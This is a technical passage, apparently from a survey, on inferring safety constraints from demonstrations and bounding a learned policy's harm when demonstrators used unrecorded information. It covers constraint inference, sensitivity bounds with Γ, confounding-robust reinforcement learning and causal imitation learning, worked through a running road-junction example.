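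A method can sometimes guarantee safety without identifying the rule. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a method by Lindner and colleagues that keeps a new policy within weighted averages of safe demonstrators' behaviour. Suppose cost is a weighted sum of measurable features, such as time spent close to other cars. If two demonstrators have expected costs of 4 and 8, a policy whose average features lie halfway between theirs has an expected cost of 6. The policy stays within any cost limit that both demonstrators meet, even if nobody knows the weights. The guarantee fails if one of the demonstrators was unsafe.

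### Whose rule is it?

A recovered rule may also depend on both the hazard and the demonstrator's vehicle. Qadri and colleagues consider a driver who avoids hitting trees in a forest. To do so, she must also avoid every position and speed from which a crash is inevitable. Her safe runs therefore cannot show whether the rule forbids only hitting trees or also forbids entering those states. Qadri and colleagues proved that, under ideal conditions, the standard method recovers the larger set of forbidden states, which depends on how the vehicle brakes and steers as well as where the trees are.

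One experiment used two simulated vehicles, one nimble and one sluggish, avoiding the same round obstacle. From about 200 demonstrations per vehicle, the method learned a larger forbidden region for the sluggish one. Applying that region to a nimble vehicle would make it more cautious than necessary. The nimble vehicle's region closely matches the obstacle itself. A sluggish vehicle can use it safely if its policy plans ahead, but a policy that only checks whether its current state is forbidden might start to turn too late.

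### When the reward is unknown too

So far the learner has known the demonstrators' reward. Knowing it matters because different combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022, *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) studies the opposite case, in which the learner knows the costs and budgets but not the reward.

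If there are no constraints and demonstrators follow a maximum-entropy model, their behaviour identifies the reward up to potential shaping. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour credit this result to Cao and colleagues and to Skalse, Abate and colleagues. Potential shaping attaches an arbitrary number η(s) to each state and changes the reward to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + η(s) − γ × E[η(s′)],

where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. Whatever this subtracts for the next state, it adds back one step later. Over a whole run everything cancels except η of the starting state, so the best policy does not change. The reward is therefore only partially identified, even with unlimited data. The result also relies on the maximum-entropy assumption, under which demonstrators take every action at least occasionally. Under some other models of imperfect choice, even more rewards fit.

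The reward is even more ambiguous when a constraint is active, meaning that the demonstrator has reached its limit. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with one situation and two actions, in which the demonstrator may choose action 2 at most 75% of the time. Action 2 is worth 2 more than action 1, so without the limit she would choose it 88% of the time. With the limit, she chooses it 75% of the time, as she would if it were worth 20 more, or any amount above about 1.1. If it were worth about 1.1 more, she would choose it 75% of the time even without the limit. An observer who did not know about the limit could not tell whether she was obeying a rule or following a mild preference.

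These cases lead to different behaviour when the limit or the environment changes. Without the limit, the demonstrator would choose action 2 on 75%, 88% or almost 100% of occasions, depending on whether it was worth 1.1, 2 or 20 more. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that, under their assumptions, a learned reward carries over to all nearby environments and all budgets only if it is known up to a constant. Knowing it up to potential shaping is not enough, because the shaping term contains the old environment's next-state probabilities, so the terms no longer cancel in an environment with different probabilities.

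They tested this on a six-by-six grid. With a flexible class of rewards, a learner that ignored the constraints fell short of the optimal value by 0.01 in the original setting and by 0.59 once the constraints were removed. A learner that accounted for the constraints and considered only rewards on the grid's boundary was almost optimal in both settings. Its success depended on knowing where the rewards could be, and that information did not come from the demonstrations.

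Constraint inference has the reverse weakness, because the constraint it infers depends on the rewards the analyst assumes. In the two-action example, an analyst will infer a limit if they assume that action 2 is worth 2 more than action 1, but not if they assume it is worth 1.1 more.

### One unsafe run

A mixed log causes a more basic problem. If a rule forbids T, the maximum-entropy formula gives any run through T a probability of zero. A single such run in the log therefore eliminates every rule that forbids T, even if thousands of other people took the longer route around it. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method requires every demonstration to obey the rule and may otherwise learn a less restrictive one.

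A strict method is more likely to label a dangerous cell safe when the log is larger. If one walker in 1,000 ignores the rule and cuts through T, a log of 100 walks has about a 10% chance of containing such a walk, and a log of 5,000 has a chance of over 99%.

A tolerant method allows for violations. One way is to suppose that a fraction ε of runs ignores the rule:

P(run) = (1 − ε) × P(run | C) + ε × P(run | no rule)

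The analyst must then either assume a value for ε or know enough about unrestrained behaviour to estimate it. Suppose 10% of walkers go straight through T. If everyone who ignores the rule takes that route, ε is 10%. If those who ignore it are careless walkers with β = 1, only two thirds of them take the direct route, so ε is 15%. An analyst who doesn't know what unrestrained walkers would do can't tell whether there is a rule at all, because the log could look the same if nine in ten walkers simply preferred to avoid T.

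Liu and colleagues use a different kind of tolerance, replacing the yes-or-no rule with a number between 0 and 1 for how permissible each action is. They compared four methods on simulated robots after adding random actions to the demonstrations, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the runs contained violations. As that share rose, the learned policies broke the true constraint more often and earned less reward before breaking it. The method closest to Scobee and Sastry's, which extends theirs to continuous movement, was the most robust, but it also performed much worse at 80%.

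Deliberate violations could be more misleading than these random ones, which rarely benefit the demonstrator. A demonstrator who cuts through T to save time behaves exactly as people would if T were allowed.

Errors also occurred without contamination. In a highway simulation by Liu and colleagues, agents learned from demonstrations that contained no violations. Depending on the method, the resulting policies still broke a speed constraint in 14% to 33% of runs and a distance constraint in 19% to 41%.

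### Demonstrators with different aims or different rules

Mixing demonstrators can help if they all obey the same rule but have different goals. Suppose another group in the grid needs to get from X to Z. Walking straight through Y would imply that the bottom row is allowed, while taking the longer route through L, C and R would imply that Y is forbidden. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-Task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) uses this variety to learn a tighter set of constraints.

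The learner does not need to know which preferences each demonstrator had. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) mixed 20 unlabelled runs on a six-by-six grid, 10 by simulated walkers who preferred grass and 10 by walkers who preferred rocks. Neither group could enter water. Their method alternates between estimating which group produced each run, estimating each group's preferences, and adding forbidden cells that make the whole log more likely. It correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked several harmless cells that neither group had any reason to visit. The method considers only cells that no run entered, so a single unsafe run through a forbidden cell would prevent it from marking that cell.

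However, the demonstrators may not all follow the same rule. In *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues address logs in which different groups obey different constraints. Because a single constraint function explains such logs poorly, they infer a separate one for each type of demonstrator. If some walkers avoid T and others cut through it, this approach could recover one rule that forbids T and another that doesn't. As with clusters of drivers, someone would still have to say which group was safe.

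Adopting every prohibition that any group followed would avoid that choice and would correctly forbid T here. But the groups' rules may be incompatible. If one group of robots must stay to the left of a line and another must stay to the right, combining their rules would forbid both sides. Allowing everything that either group did would remove both restrictions.

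## How tightly can harm be bounded when demonstrators used unrecorded information?

A learner would not need to know how the demonstrators chose their actions if the log could show directly that a proposed policy does little harm. In the junction example, the log was consistent with either fast or slow driving being safer, because nobody recorded whether a pedestrian was near. The log still bounds the harm from each speed, and how tight those bounds are depends on what we assume about the missing information.

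### Bounds without assumptions

Suppose a policy makes every driver go fast. On 600 of the 1,000 passes the driver went fast anyway, so the policy changes nothing and the 30 recorded near misses still happen. On the other 400 passes the driver went slowly, and the log contains no evidence of what would have happened at speed. Anywhere from none to all of those 400 could have ended in a near miss, so the total is between 30 and 430 in 1,000.

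The same reasoning works for any action x:

P(harm, x) ≤ P(harm | do(x)) ≤ P(harm, x) + P(not x)

P(harm, x) is the share of all passes on which the driver chose x and harm followed. The bounds on the probability of harm are 3% to 43% for driving fast and 4% to 64% for driving slowly.

*Towards Estimating Bounds on the Effect of Policies under Unobserved Confounding* (Bellot and Chiappa) calls these the natural bounds and credits them to work by Manski and Robins in the early 1990s. The bounds hold whatever the hidden factors are. They do require that future traffic resembles the log and that a driver who would have gone fast anyway fares the same when the policy sets that speed, though they are often called assumption-free. The calculation is the same as for the faulty recorder, except that here every pass is missing the outcome at the speed the driver did not choose.

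The two ranges overlap almost completely and both contain the 6% budget, so the log cannot show which speed is safer or whether either is safe. A longer log would only locate the ends of the ranges more precisely. With two actions, the ranges overlap in any log, because the upper end for driving fast includes every slow pass as a near miss, while the lower end for driving slowly includes only the slow passes that actually were near misses.

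Without further assumptions, we can certify a single action as safe from a log only if demonstrators almost always took it. The upper bound on harm from driving fast could fall to 6% only if drivers went fast on at least 94% of passes.

Bellot and Chiappa extend the bounds to policies that choose at random or respond to the recorded situation. A policy that goes fast on a random 60% of passes would cause near misses on somewhere between 3.4% and 51.4% of them. The drivers also went fast on 60% of passes, and we know their rate exactly: 7%. But they chose which passes to take fast, perhaps by looking for pedestrians, and a coin does not. (Whether a learner can match demonstrators who saw more than it does is a separate question.)

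Knowing something about how the log was produced can narrow the range. Suppose a timer, not the driver, switches on a car's warning light for half the passes. The light is then on for half the passes at each speed and half the near misses. The natural bounds for driving fast with the light on are 1.5% to 71.5%, because only 300 passes match that policy. Someone who knows about the timer can count each of those passes twice, which brings the range back to 3% to 43%. Bellot and Chiappa's method searches a diagram of causes and effects for actions like switching on this light. The diagram is an assumption, but here anyone could check it by looking at the timer.

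Natural bounds are almost useless when the action is a continuous quantity such as speed. Hardly any driver goes at exactly 47.3 km/h, so P(not x) is close to 1 and the bounds allow nearly any amount of harm. *Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding* (Zhang, 2026) gives two models in which a hidden factor affects both the action x and the outcome. In both, every recorded outcome equals 3x². If x is instead set independently of the hidden factor, the average outcome is 1 − x² in one model and x² + ½ in the other, so x = 0 is the best action in the first and the worst in the second.

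Zhang narrows the range by assuming that outcomes and choices change smoothly, at rates the analyst must state in advance. Suppose drivers who go at 50 km/h have near misses on 5% of passes. If the analyst assumes, without having observed these drivers at other speeds, that an extra 1 km/h changes anyone's risk by at most half a percentage point, then the same drivers would have near misses on 3% to 7% of passes at 54 km/h.

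### Limiting the hidden influence

For driving fast to cause near misses on 43% of passes, every one of the 400 slow drivers must have been in a situation where going fast would have ended in a near miss. That is possible but hard to believe. The marginal sensitivity model, which Tan introduced in 2006, rules out such extremes by limiting how strongly a hidden confounder can influence the choice of action. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, state the limit in terms of odds, meaning the probability of taking an action divided by the probability of not taking it. For a hidden factor u, in any recorded situation,

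1/Γ ≤ (odds of x given u) ÷ (overall odds of x) ≤ Γ

If Γ is 1, the hidden factor has no influence on the choice. A larger Γ allows it more influence.

At the junction, the overall odds of going fast are 600 to 400, or 1.5. If Γ is 2, the odds given any value of the hidden factor are between 0.75 and 3, so drivers who see that value go fast between 43% and 75% of the time.

To turn this into a bound on harm, let h be the share of the 400 slow passes that would have ended in a near miss at speed. Then

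P(harm | do(fast)) = 0.03 + 0.4 × h

The natural bounds allow h to be anything from 0% to 100%. Without confounding, h would be 5%, the same as on the fast passes. By Bayes' rule, a limit of Γ on the odds keeps h between 5% ÷ Γ and 5% × Γ, unless Γ is very large. At Γ = 2, h is between 2.5% and 10%, so driving fast would cause near misses on 4% to 7% of passes.

For driving slowly, the unknown is what would have happened on the 600 fast passes. The recorded rate of 10% becomes 5% to 20%, and the range is 0.04 + 0.6 × 5% = 7% to 0.04 + 0.6 × 20% = 16%. Other values of Γ give these ranges:

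| Limit on the hidden influence | Always fast | Always slow |
|---|---|---|
| Γ = 1 (no confounding) | 5% | 10% |
| Γ = 1.5 | 4.3% to 6% | 8% to 13% |
| Γ = 2 | 4% to 7% | 7% to 16% |
| Γ = 3 | 3.7% to 9% | 6% to 22% |
| Γ = 4.5 | 3.4% to 12% | 5.3% to 31% |
| No limit | 3% to 43% | 4% to 64% |

These figures treat the log's frequencies as exact, and sampling error would widen the bounds a little. Dorn and Yap (2024) show in *Sensitivity Analysis for Linear Estimators* that the bounds in the top row, the bottom row and everything between them belong to one family.

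At Γ = 2 the two ranges touch at 7%, so driving fast is certain to be safer only if Γ is below 2. Driving fast is certain to stay within the 6% budget only if Γ is at most 1.5, while driving slowly is certain to exceed it for any Γ below 3.

A tie at Γ = 2 could happen. Suppose some hazard is present on 467 of the passes, and drivers go fast on 43% of those and on 75% of the rest. Near misses happen on 15% of the passes with the hazard, whatever the speed, and on none of the others. This would produce the same log even though speed had no effect on near misses.

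### Where does Γ come from?

An analyst cannot determine Γ from the log. The 1,000 passes are consistent with Γ = 1, where drivers ignored everything unrecorded. They are also consistent with the pedestrian explanation, where the odds of driving fast were one third near a pedestrian and 1.5 overall, which differ by a factor of 4.5. If the pedestrian explanation is correct, an analyst who assumed Γ = 2 would conclude that driving fast causes near misses on at most 7% of passes and is no worse than driving slowly. The true near-miss rates would be 10.6% for driving fast and 5.8% for driving slowly.

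Analysts therefore look elsewhere for a value of Γ. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) describes a way to calibrate it against recorded variables. The analyst hides a variable such as age, measures how much it shifts the odds of treatment, and asks whether an unrecorded variable could plausibly matter as much. According to *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), policymakers choose the parameter from their prior beliefs. The paper also compares the model's bounds with bounds from outside the log, taken from a job-training study that randomised eligibility.

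Calibration against recorded variables seems least trustworthy for questions of safety. Logs tend to include routine things like the time of day, but an unrecorded event, such as a child running into the road, could change a driver's behaviour far more than any of them.

Confounding can be strong enough to reverse a conclusion even in careful medical research. Kallus and Zhou give the example of hormone replacement therapy. An observational study associated it with 40–50% less coronary heart disease, but investigators had to stop the hormone arm of the parallel clinical trial early because patients in that arm had a dangerously high incidence of heart disease.

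An analyst can avoid choosing Γ by reporting the value at which each conclusion fails, such as the 1.5, 2 and 3 above. Readers can then judge whether drivers might have responded that strongly to information missing from the log.

### What sharper bounds gain

Bounds can also be wider than the assumptions require. Kallus and Zhou calculate their bounds by reweighting. If drivers go fast with probability p in given circumstances, each fast pass recorded in those circumstances stands for 1/p passes in total. At Γ = 2, p is between 43% and 75%, so each fast pass stands for between 1.33 and 2.33 passes. In the worst case, all 30 near misses have the largest weight, so together they stand for 70 passes. The other 570 fast passes must then stand for the remaining 930, which is possible within the range of weights, and the result is 7%, as before.

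Kallus and Zhou instead choose any weights within the limits and divide by their sum, whatever that sum is. The worst case gives each near miss a weight of 2.33 and every other fast pass a weight of 1.33. These weights add up to 830, and 70 in 830 is 8.4%. Rescaling them to cover all 1,000 passes would push some past the limit set by Γ. For driving slowly, the same procedure lowers the bottom of the range from 7% to 4.6%, so driving fast is certain to be safer only if Γ is below about 1.45, compared with 2 for the sharp bounds.

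Kallus and Zhou call their bounds sharp, which is true for the set of weights they allow. Hess and colleagues classify these bounds as not sharp and give a formula for sharp ones. For each situation and action, the formula splits the recorded outcomes at a point that depends on Γ, then gives the worst ones more weight and the rest less. At Γ = 2, the worst third get more weight. Near misses make up 5% of the recorded fast passes and all fall in that third, where the weight is 1.4, so the upper bound on their rate is 1.4 × 5% = 7%.

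The formula replaces a search over possible weights, which Hess and colleagues describe as unstable. Their estimator for it has the lowest possible variance among unbiased estimators. In simulations where their method and Kallus and Zhou's both had the correct Γ, sharpness helped most when confounding was strong. They measured how much each learned policy improved the outcome compared with choosing at random. With Γ at 10, the improvement was 0.64 for their method and 0.16 for Kallus and Zhou's. With Γ at 2, it was 1.12 for their method and 1.21 for Kallus and Zhou's, and a standard method that ignored confounding did best, at 1.31.

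Hess and colleagues also used data from the International Stroke Trial, which randomised its treatments. They created confounding by dropping patients from the training data according to treatment and blood pressure, then deleting the blood-pressure column. Their method did best with Γ set to 24, but they could tell this only because they had a randomised trial to check against. Someone with only the altered records would have had no particular reason to choose 24.

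### Longer runs

The effect of unrecorded information can compound over a sequence of decisions. If it can distort the odds of each choice by a factor of 2, it can distort the odds of ten choices in a row by a factor of 1,024. Namkoong and colleagues warn in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) that the resulting bias can grow exponentially with the length of the sequence, even when the influence on each decision is limited.

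*Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (Bruns-Smith, 2022) notes that informative bounds were found only when confounding affected a single step. It contrasts this with *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which found that useful bounds are possible for processes that continue indefinitely. Both approaches were hard to compute for runs of fixed length with confounding at every step.

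Another approach is to apply the natural bounds one step at a time. An ordinary Bellman equation calculates the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the value of the situation it leads to. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a causal version that gives a worst-case value from confounded data. For costs and a fixed policy, leaving out discounting, it becomes

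C(s, a) = P(a | s) × [c(s, a) + average of C(s′)] + P(not a | s) × [c_max + largest C(s′)]

C(s, a) is the worst-case total cost of taking action a in situation s and following the policy afterwards, and C(s′) is the worst-case total cost from the next situation, s′, onwards. The average cost c(s, a) and the average over next situations come from the log. When demonstrators took a different action, the equation uses the largest possible immediate cost, c_max, and the worst possible next situation.

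Suppose cars leave the junction onto either a quiet street, where the worst-case harm is 0.1, or a school street, where it is 0.9. Every fast pass in the log led to the quiet street, so a naive estimate of the total harm from driving fast is 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15. The causal equation gives 0.6 × (0.05 + 0.1) + 0.4 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.85, because the slow drivers might have had a near miss and then ended up on the school street if they had driven fast. Without the later street, the result would be 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.43, the natural bound.

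The equation assumes that the environment redraws the hidden factors at every step. Rain that lasts for a whole journey breaks this assumption. So does a persistent difference in skill between demonstrators, if the log omits it and it affects what happens next. Such differences are likely among the demonstrators in a mixed log.

Replacing the worst-case choices with best-case ones gives the most optimistic value that fits the data. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) uses this value to derive rewards that guide further learning, and *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) applies the approach to continuous control. For cost, the optimistic value is the least harm that any policy might achieve from a given situation. If even that is high, it could show that the situation is dangerous under every policy.

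Li and colleagues tested the pessimistic version on twelve Atari video games. The demonstrator was a strong agent that saw the whole screen, while the learner saw only part of it. In Pong, the learner could not see the opponent's position. The demonstrator hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so central shots looked better in the data than they were. When trained with the causal equation, the learner instead aimed for the corners, where the opponent could not return the ball.

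The causal learner averaged 1.04 over the twelve games, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1. Standard learners with the same hidden areas averaged 0.09 to 0.13. The causal learner beat the demonstrator in seven games but fell well short in some others, such as Breakout, where it scored 131 to the demonstrator's 219.

These results are good evidence that pessimism can stop a learner from copying misleading patterns, but weaker evidence about safety. The scores measure success at the game, not harm. Li and colleagues hid parts of the screen that the demonstrator relied on, but at least in Pong, a player could win without seeing them. A driver who can't see pedestrians may have no equally good alternative. The demonstrator also kept supplying new play during training, which a fixed log cannot do. Finally, the learner estimated the worst next situation from a random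 sample, so it could have missed a worse one.

### Adding experiments

Experiments can narrow the range without assuming a value for Γ, even when they record less than the log does. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial population in which two yes-or-no attributes, A and B, affect who does well. They want to find the share of the population that lacks A, has B and would do well if everyone received a treatment. The true share is 0.81.

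In the log, half of the people in that group received the treatment, and all of those treated did well. The log doesn't show how the other half would have done if treated, so the lower bound is 0.405.

An experiment then assigns the treatment at random but records only A. It shows that 81% of the population lack A and do well when treated. Some of them might also lack B, which would put them outside the group. According to the log, 9% of the population lack both attributes. Half of those people received the treatment and did badly, so at most the other half, 4.5% of the population, could be among the 81%. The lower bound rises to 0.81 − 0.045 = 0.765.

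Another experiment records only B and finds that 1% of the population lack B and do well when treated. The log shows that at least half of these people have A. So at most 0.5% of the population lack both attributes and do well when treated, which raises the lower bound to 0.805.

Joshi and colleagues proved that no other lower bound from these three sources is consistently better. Larger experiments would not close the remaining gap of 0.005, but an experiment that recorded both attributes would give 0.81 directly. Either of the two experiments alone would leave the lower bound at zero. Together they would give 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.80 without the log, which adds only another 0.005.

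An experiment to measure harm may itself be dangerous. A trial of fast driving at the junction, for example, would put pedestrians at risk. But the operator only needs to test the speed they hope to certify. They could measure the harm of slow driving directly by telling drivers to go slowly on randomly chosen passes. If that harm turned out to be 5.8%, as in the pedestrian explanation, slow driving would be within budget, and the operator would not need to narrow the 3% to 43% range for fast driving.

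### Doing no worse than the demonstrators

Joshi and colleagues also use their bounds to choose a policy. For each candidate, they calculate the worst performance consistent with the data and subtract the performance of the current policy, which they assume produced the log. They then choose the candidate with the largest difference. If that difference is zero or more, the new policy does at least as well as the current one in every case consistent with the data.

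With only a log and no further assumptions, a policy can at best tie with the demonstrators on this test. The drivers had near misses on 7% of passes, 3% while going fast and 4% while going slowly. The worst case for always driving fast keeps the 3% and assumes that every slow pass would have ended in a near miss, which brings the total to 43%. This total can't be lower than the drivers' 7%, because the slow passes include the 4% that did end in near misses. The same argument applies to any policy and any log, so proving an improvement requires experiments or a limit such as Γ.

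A policy may still improve on the old one even when the improvement can't be proved. Joshi and colleagues tested their method on a confounded log they built from the International Stroke Trial. Policies learned from the log's bounds alone did better than the behaviour policy, and adding experimental data made little difference.

Kallus and Zhou use a similar test with a limit on confounding. Their policy does no worse than the baseline, apart from sampling error, as long as the true confounding is within the assumed Γ. They designed the method for medicine, where this guarantee is meaningful because the baseline is usually a standard of care that earlier evidence supports.

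A mixed log has no such baseline. Suppose half the drivers at the junction were careful and had near misses on 2% of their passes, while the other half were reckless and had them on 12%. A policy that matches the overall rate of 7% would still cause 3.5 times as many near misses per pass as the careful drivers did.

The baseline of 7% is also above the budget of 6%. At Γ = 2, driving fast causes near misses on at most 7% of passes, so it meets the requirement to do no worse than the drivers but might still exceed the budget. If the outcome is a reward, this requirement may not measure harm at all, since a policy can earn more than the demonstrators while hurting more people.

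Joshi and colleagues mention in a footnote that the threshold could be any number. For safety, the natural choice is the budget, with cost as the outcome. The threshold then no longer depends on how the demonstrators behaved, but the test is harder to pass whenever they were over budget.

### Are the widest bounds any use?

Critics often complain that worst-case bounds are too wide to guide decisions. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, traces an early version of this complaint to the statistician William Cochran. In 1954 Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a worst-case treatment of missing survey answers, but by 1977 Cochran thought the resulting values were too large to be useful. Kallus and Zhou similarly call Manski's own approach highly conservative because it doesn't use what the recorded variables show about how people chose.

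They think that even a limit of Γ on every case may be too pessimistic if hidden factors matter only in a few exceptional ones. As an alternative, they also cap how far the weights can move on average. This narrows the bounds further, but the analyst has to choose the cap as well as Γ.

Manski's Law of Decreasing Credibility holds that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. He recommends starting with what the data and weak assumptions establish, then showing what each stronger assumption adds. If the range is wide, researchers should accept that they can't draw the conclusion they wanted. For the junction, reporting only "4% to 7%" leaves out the most doubtful part of the argument, the assumption that Γ is at most 2.

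It is still possible to choose between policies when the range of possible harm is wide. Manski favours minimax regret, which selects the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. At the junction, with no limit on confounding, driving fast could be worse than driving slowly by up to 43 − 4 = 39 percentage points, and driving slowly could be worse than driving fast by up to 64 − 3 = 61. The rule therefore selects driving fast, mainly because more drivers went fast, which left fewer unknown outcomes for that speed. If the pedestrian explanation is right, this is the more dangerous policy. Minimax regret may be reasonable when a doctor must give one of two treatments, but its choice is not evidence that a policy is safe.

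For certifying safety, Manski's argument is stronger, because a false certificate can lead to injuries while a wide range only delays a decision. But the complaint is still serious, because without assumptions almost no policy could be certified at a junction where drivers varied their speed, not even slow driving in the world where slow driving is safe. The solution is to collect evidence about the assumption itself. Someone could stand by the road for a day and note each car's speed and whether a pedestrian was near. A day would probably be too short to measure near misses, which are rare, but it could show that pedestrians shift the odds of going fast by a factor of about 4.5, which would rule out a Γ of 2.

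## When can a learner match demonstrators who saw more than it does?

Bounds on harm are often too wide to certify a policy, so a learner might settle for doing as well as the people it copies. It can still do worse than them if they saw something the log leaves out. In *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues give an example with two actions, 0 and 1. A fair coin sets a hidden bit to 0 or 1, and an action succeeds only if it differs from the bit. The expert sees the bit and always succeeds. Her log contains each action half the time, so a learner that copies those frequencies perfectly chooses at random and succeeds half the time.

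No other policy would do better, because any choice made without seeing the bit has a 50% chance of differing from it. A longer log would only show more precisely that the expert chose each action half the time.

The junction is a milder case. In the invented figures, drivers slowed for pedestrians and had near misses on 7% of passes. A learner that can't see pedestrians and goes fast on a random 60% of passes would have near misses on 0.6 × 10.6% + 0.4 × 5.8% = 8.7%. Deleting the 70 recorded near misses before copying wouldn't help, because 61% of the remaining 930 passes are fast, and copying that share still gives about 8.7%.

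### When copying works

In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) start from a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each factor to whatever it directly affects. They call the expert's performance imitable if, in every world that fits the diagram, unlimited data would be enough to work out a policy that produces the same distribution of outcomes as the expert's.

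Imitability is different from identification. A learner can be sure of matching the expert without knowing how well she did, since the log need not record outcomes. Conversely, in the coin example, an experiment would establish that each action succeeds half the time, but the learner would still have no policy that matches the expert.

Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give an example in which imitability depends on a camera. A driver hears horns from surrounding cars, but the learner has no microphone. The horns depend on where those cars are and affect the outcome only through what the driver does. One path in the diagram is therefore

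driver's action ← horn ← car alongside → outcome

If the learner has cameras facing every way, it sees the car alongside. Once the arrangement of cars is known, the horn adds no information about the outcome, so the path between the horn and the outcome is blocked. The learner can then match the driver's results by copying what she did in each arrangement. Without side cameras, the path stays open, and in this example every policy the learner could follow succeeds only half the time, while the driver always succeeds.

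The general test is a version of the backdoor criterion. When the arrows that leave the action are removed, the remaining paths between action and outcome run through the reasons for the action. The learner needs a set of variables Z that it observes, that the action does not influence, and that blocks all those paths. If such a set exists, the learner should take action x with probability P(x | z). Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a single decision, performance is imitable exactly when such a set exists. At the junction, the path from speed back to the pedestrian and on to the near miss is open, and the log contains no variable that blocks it.

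Using every available variable can make imitation worse. Zhang and colleagues simulated a highway where a driver responds to the front car's tail light, which the learner can't see. The car to the left responds to that light and to the weather, which affects the outcome but not the driver's choices. A learner that uses the left-hand car's braking as a clue to the tail light therefore starts responding to the weather too. When the learner used only the front car's speed, the distance between its outcome distribution and the driver's was 0.002, where zero means identical. Adding the left-hand car's braking raised the distance to 0.29.

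Sometimes a learner can use the numbers in a log to match the demonstrators even when the diagram alone doesn't show how. Suppose the log records how close each car came to anything in its path, and harm depends only on that distance. If the learner can work out from the log how each policy would change the distance, it can look for a policy that reproduces the recorded distances, which would also reproduce the demonstrators' level of harm.

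### Several decisions in a row

When there is more than one decision, a later choice can make up for an earlier mistake. Suppose a driver hears on the radio which of two lanes is closed ahead, so she moves into the open lane and stays there. A road sign later shows which lane is closed, while there is still time to change. A learner without a radio has to guess at first, but it can read the sign and change lanes if it guessed wrong.

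In the log, both the sign and the driver's current lane predict her final lane perfectly. A learner that copies her by staying in its current lane ends up in the closed lane half the time, while one that copies her by taking the lane the sign shows as open is always right. If the sign came after the last chance to change lanes, no policy could be guaranteed to match her.

The sequential criterion of Kumor and colleagues covers such cases. It works backwards from the last decision and checks each one in a diagram where all later decisions already follow the learner's policy. A decision passes if observed variables block the paths described above, or if it no longer affects the outcome in that diagram. They proved that a learner can match the demonstrators' performance if and only if every decision can pass, and gave an efficient algorithm for finding the right inputs.

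They also drew 10,000 random models for each of four diagrams. On a diagram like the radio example, a learner using their choice of inputs had an average error of 0.04 percentage points in the expected outcome, compared with 0.26 for a learner that used everything it could see. On a diagram where no policy is guaranteed to match the expert, copying had an average error of 0.19 points. The drops from 100% to 50% come from examples built to make the learner fail. When the criterion fails, the learner is no longer guaranteed to match the expert, but it may still do nearly as well.

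Someone has to supply the causal diagram, and the log may not contain enough information to check it. Suppose a traffic log leaves out tail lights. Copying works if the light affects only the following driver's decision, but fails if it also affects the outcome directly, and we can't tell from the log which is true.

### When no policy is guaranteed to match

Ruan and colleagues consider hidden factors that may affect both the reward and the next situation. They prove (Theorem 1) that if every combination of situation, action and outcome has nonzero probability in the log distribution, then the log fits at least one environment in which every policy based on the recorded situation earns less than the expert.

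The proof for one step is short. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1. The log shows what action x earned when the expert chose it, but x might have earned nothing on every other occasion. In that worst case, always taking x earns P(x) × E[Y | x], where Y is the reward. This gives

expert: Σₓ P(x) × E[Y | x]

learner: Σₓ π(x) × P(x) × E[Y | x]

The expert receives every term in full, while the learner receives only a fraction π(x) of each. These fractions add up to 1, so the learner always earns less when there are two or more actions.

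At the junction, the drivers had near misses on 7% of passes. In the worst environment, a learner that always goes fast has them on 43% of passes, and one that always goes slowly has them on 64%. A learner that mixes the two speeds has a rate between these.

For longer runs, the proof works backwards from the last step. The worst environment also sends the learner to the worst next situation as often as the log allows.

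That environment requires demonstrators with extraordinary foresight. At the junction, every driver who went slowly would have had a near miss going fast, and every driver who went fast would have had one going slowly. The theorem does not imply that the real environment is like this. If the pedestrian explanation is right, always driving slowly leads to near misses on 5.8% of passes, compared with the drivers' 7%, though the learner can't tell this from the log. A limit on the hidden influence can restore the guarantee, as Γ = 2 does for always driving fast.

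### When hidden factors affect only part of the environment

Between full confounding and none, Ruan and colleagues found two cases where a guarantee is sometimes possible.

| Hidden factors affect | Can the learner be sure of matching the expert? | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reward nor next situation | Yes, with enough data | Standard imitation |
| Reward only | If the worst-case gap is zero or less | CAIL-R |
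| Next situation only | If the worst-case gap is zero or less | CAIL-T |
| Both | No | None |

If hidden factors affect only the reward, the learner can tell correctly from the log where each action leads. It still has no guarantee for a single decision, because the one-step proof involves only the reward. But over a longer run, it can go where its guaranteed reward is high. Suppose an expert spends half her time on a main road, where she earns 0.9 per step, and half on a back road, where she earns 0.2. Her average is 0.55. On the main road she takes the same action 90% of the time. A learner that stays on the main road and always takes that action earns at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, even if the action would have earned nothing whenever she avoided it.

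CAIL-R looks for policies like this by minimising the largest possible value of

Σ r(s, x) × P(x | s) × [ρ(s) − π(x | s) × ρ_π(s)]

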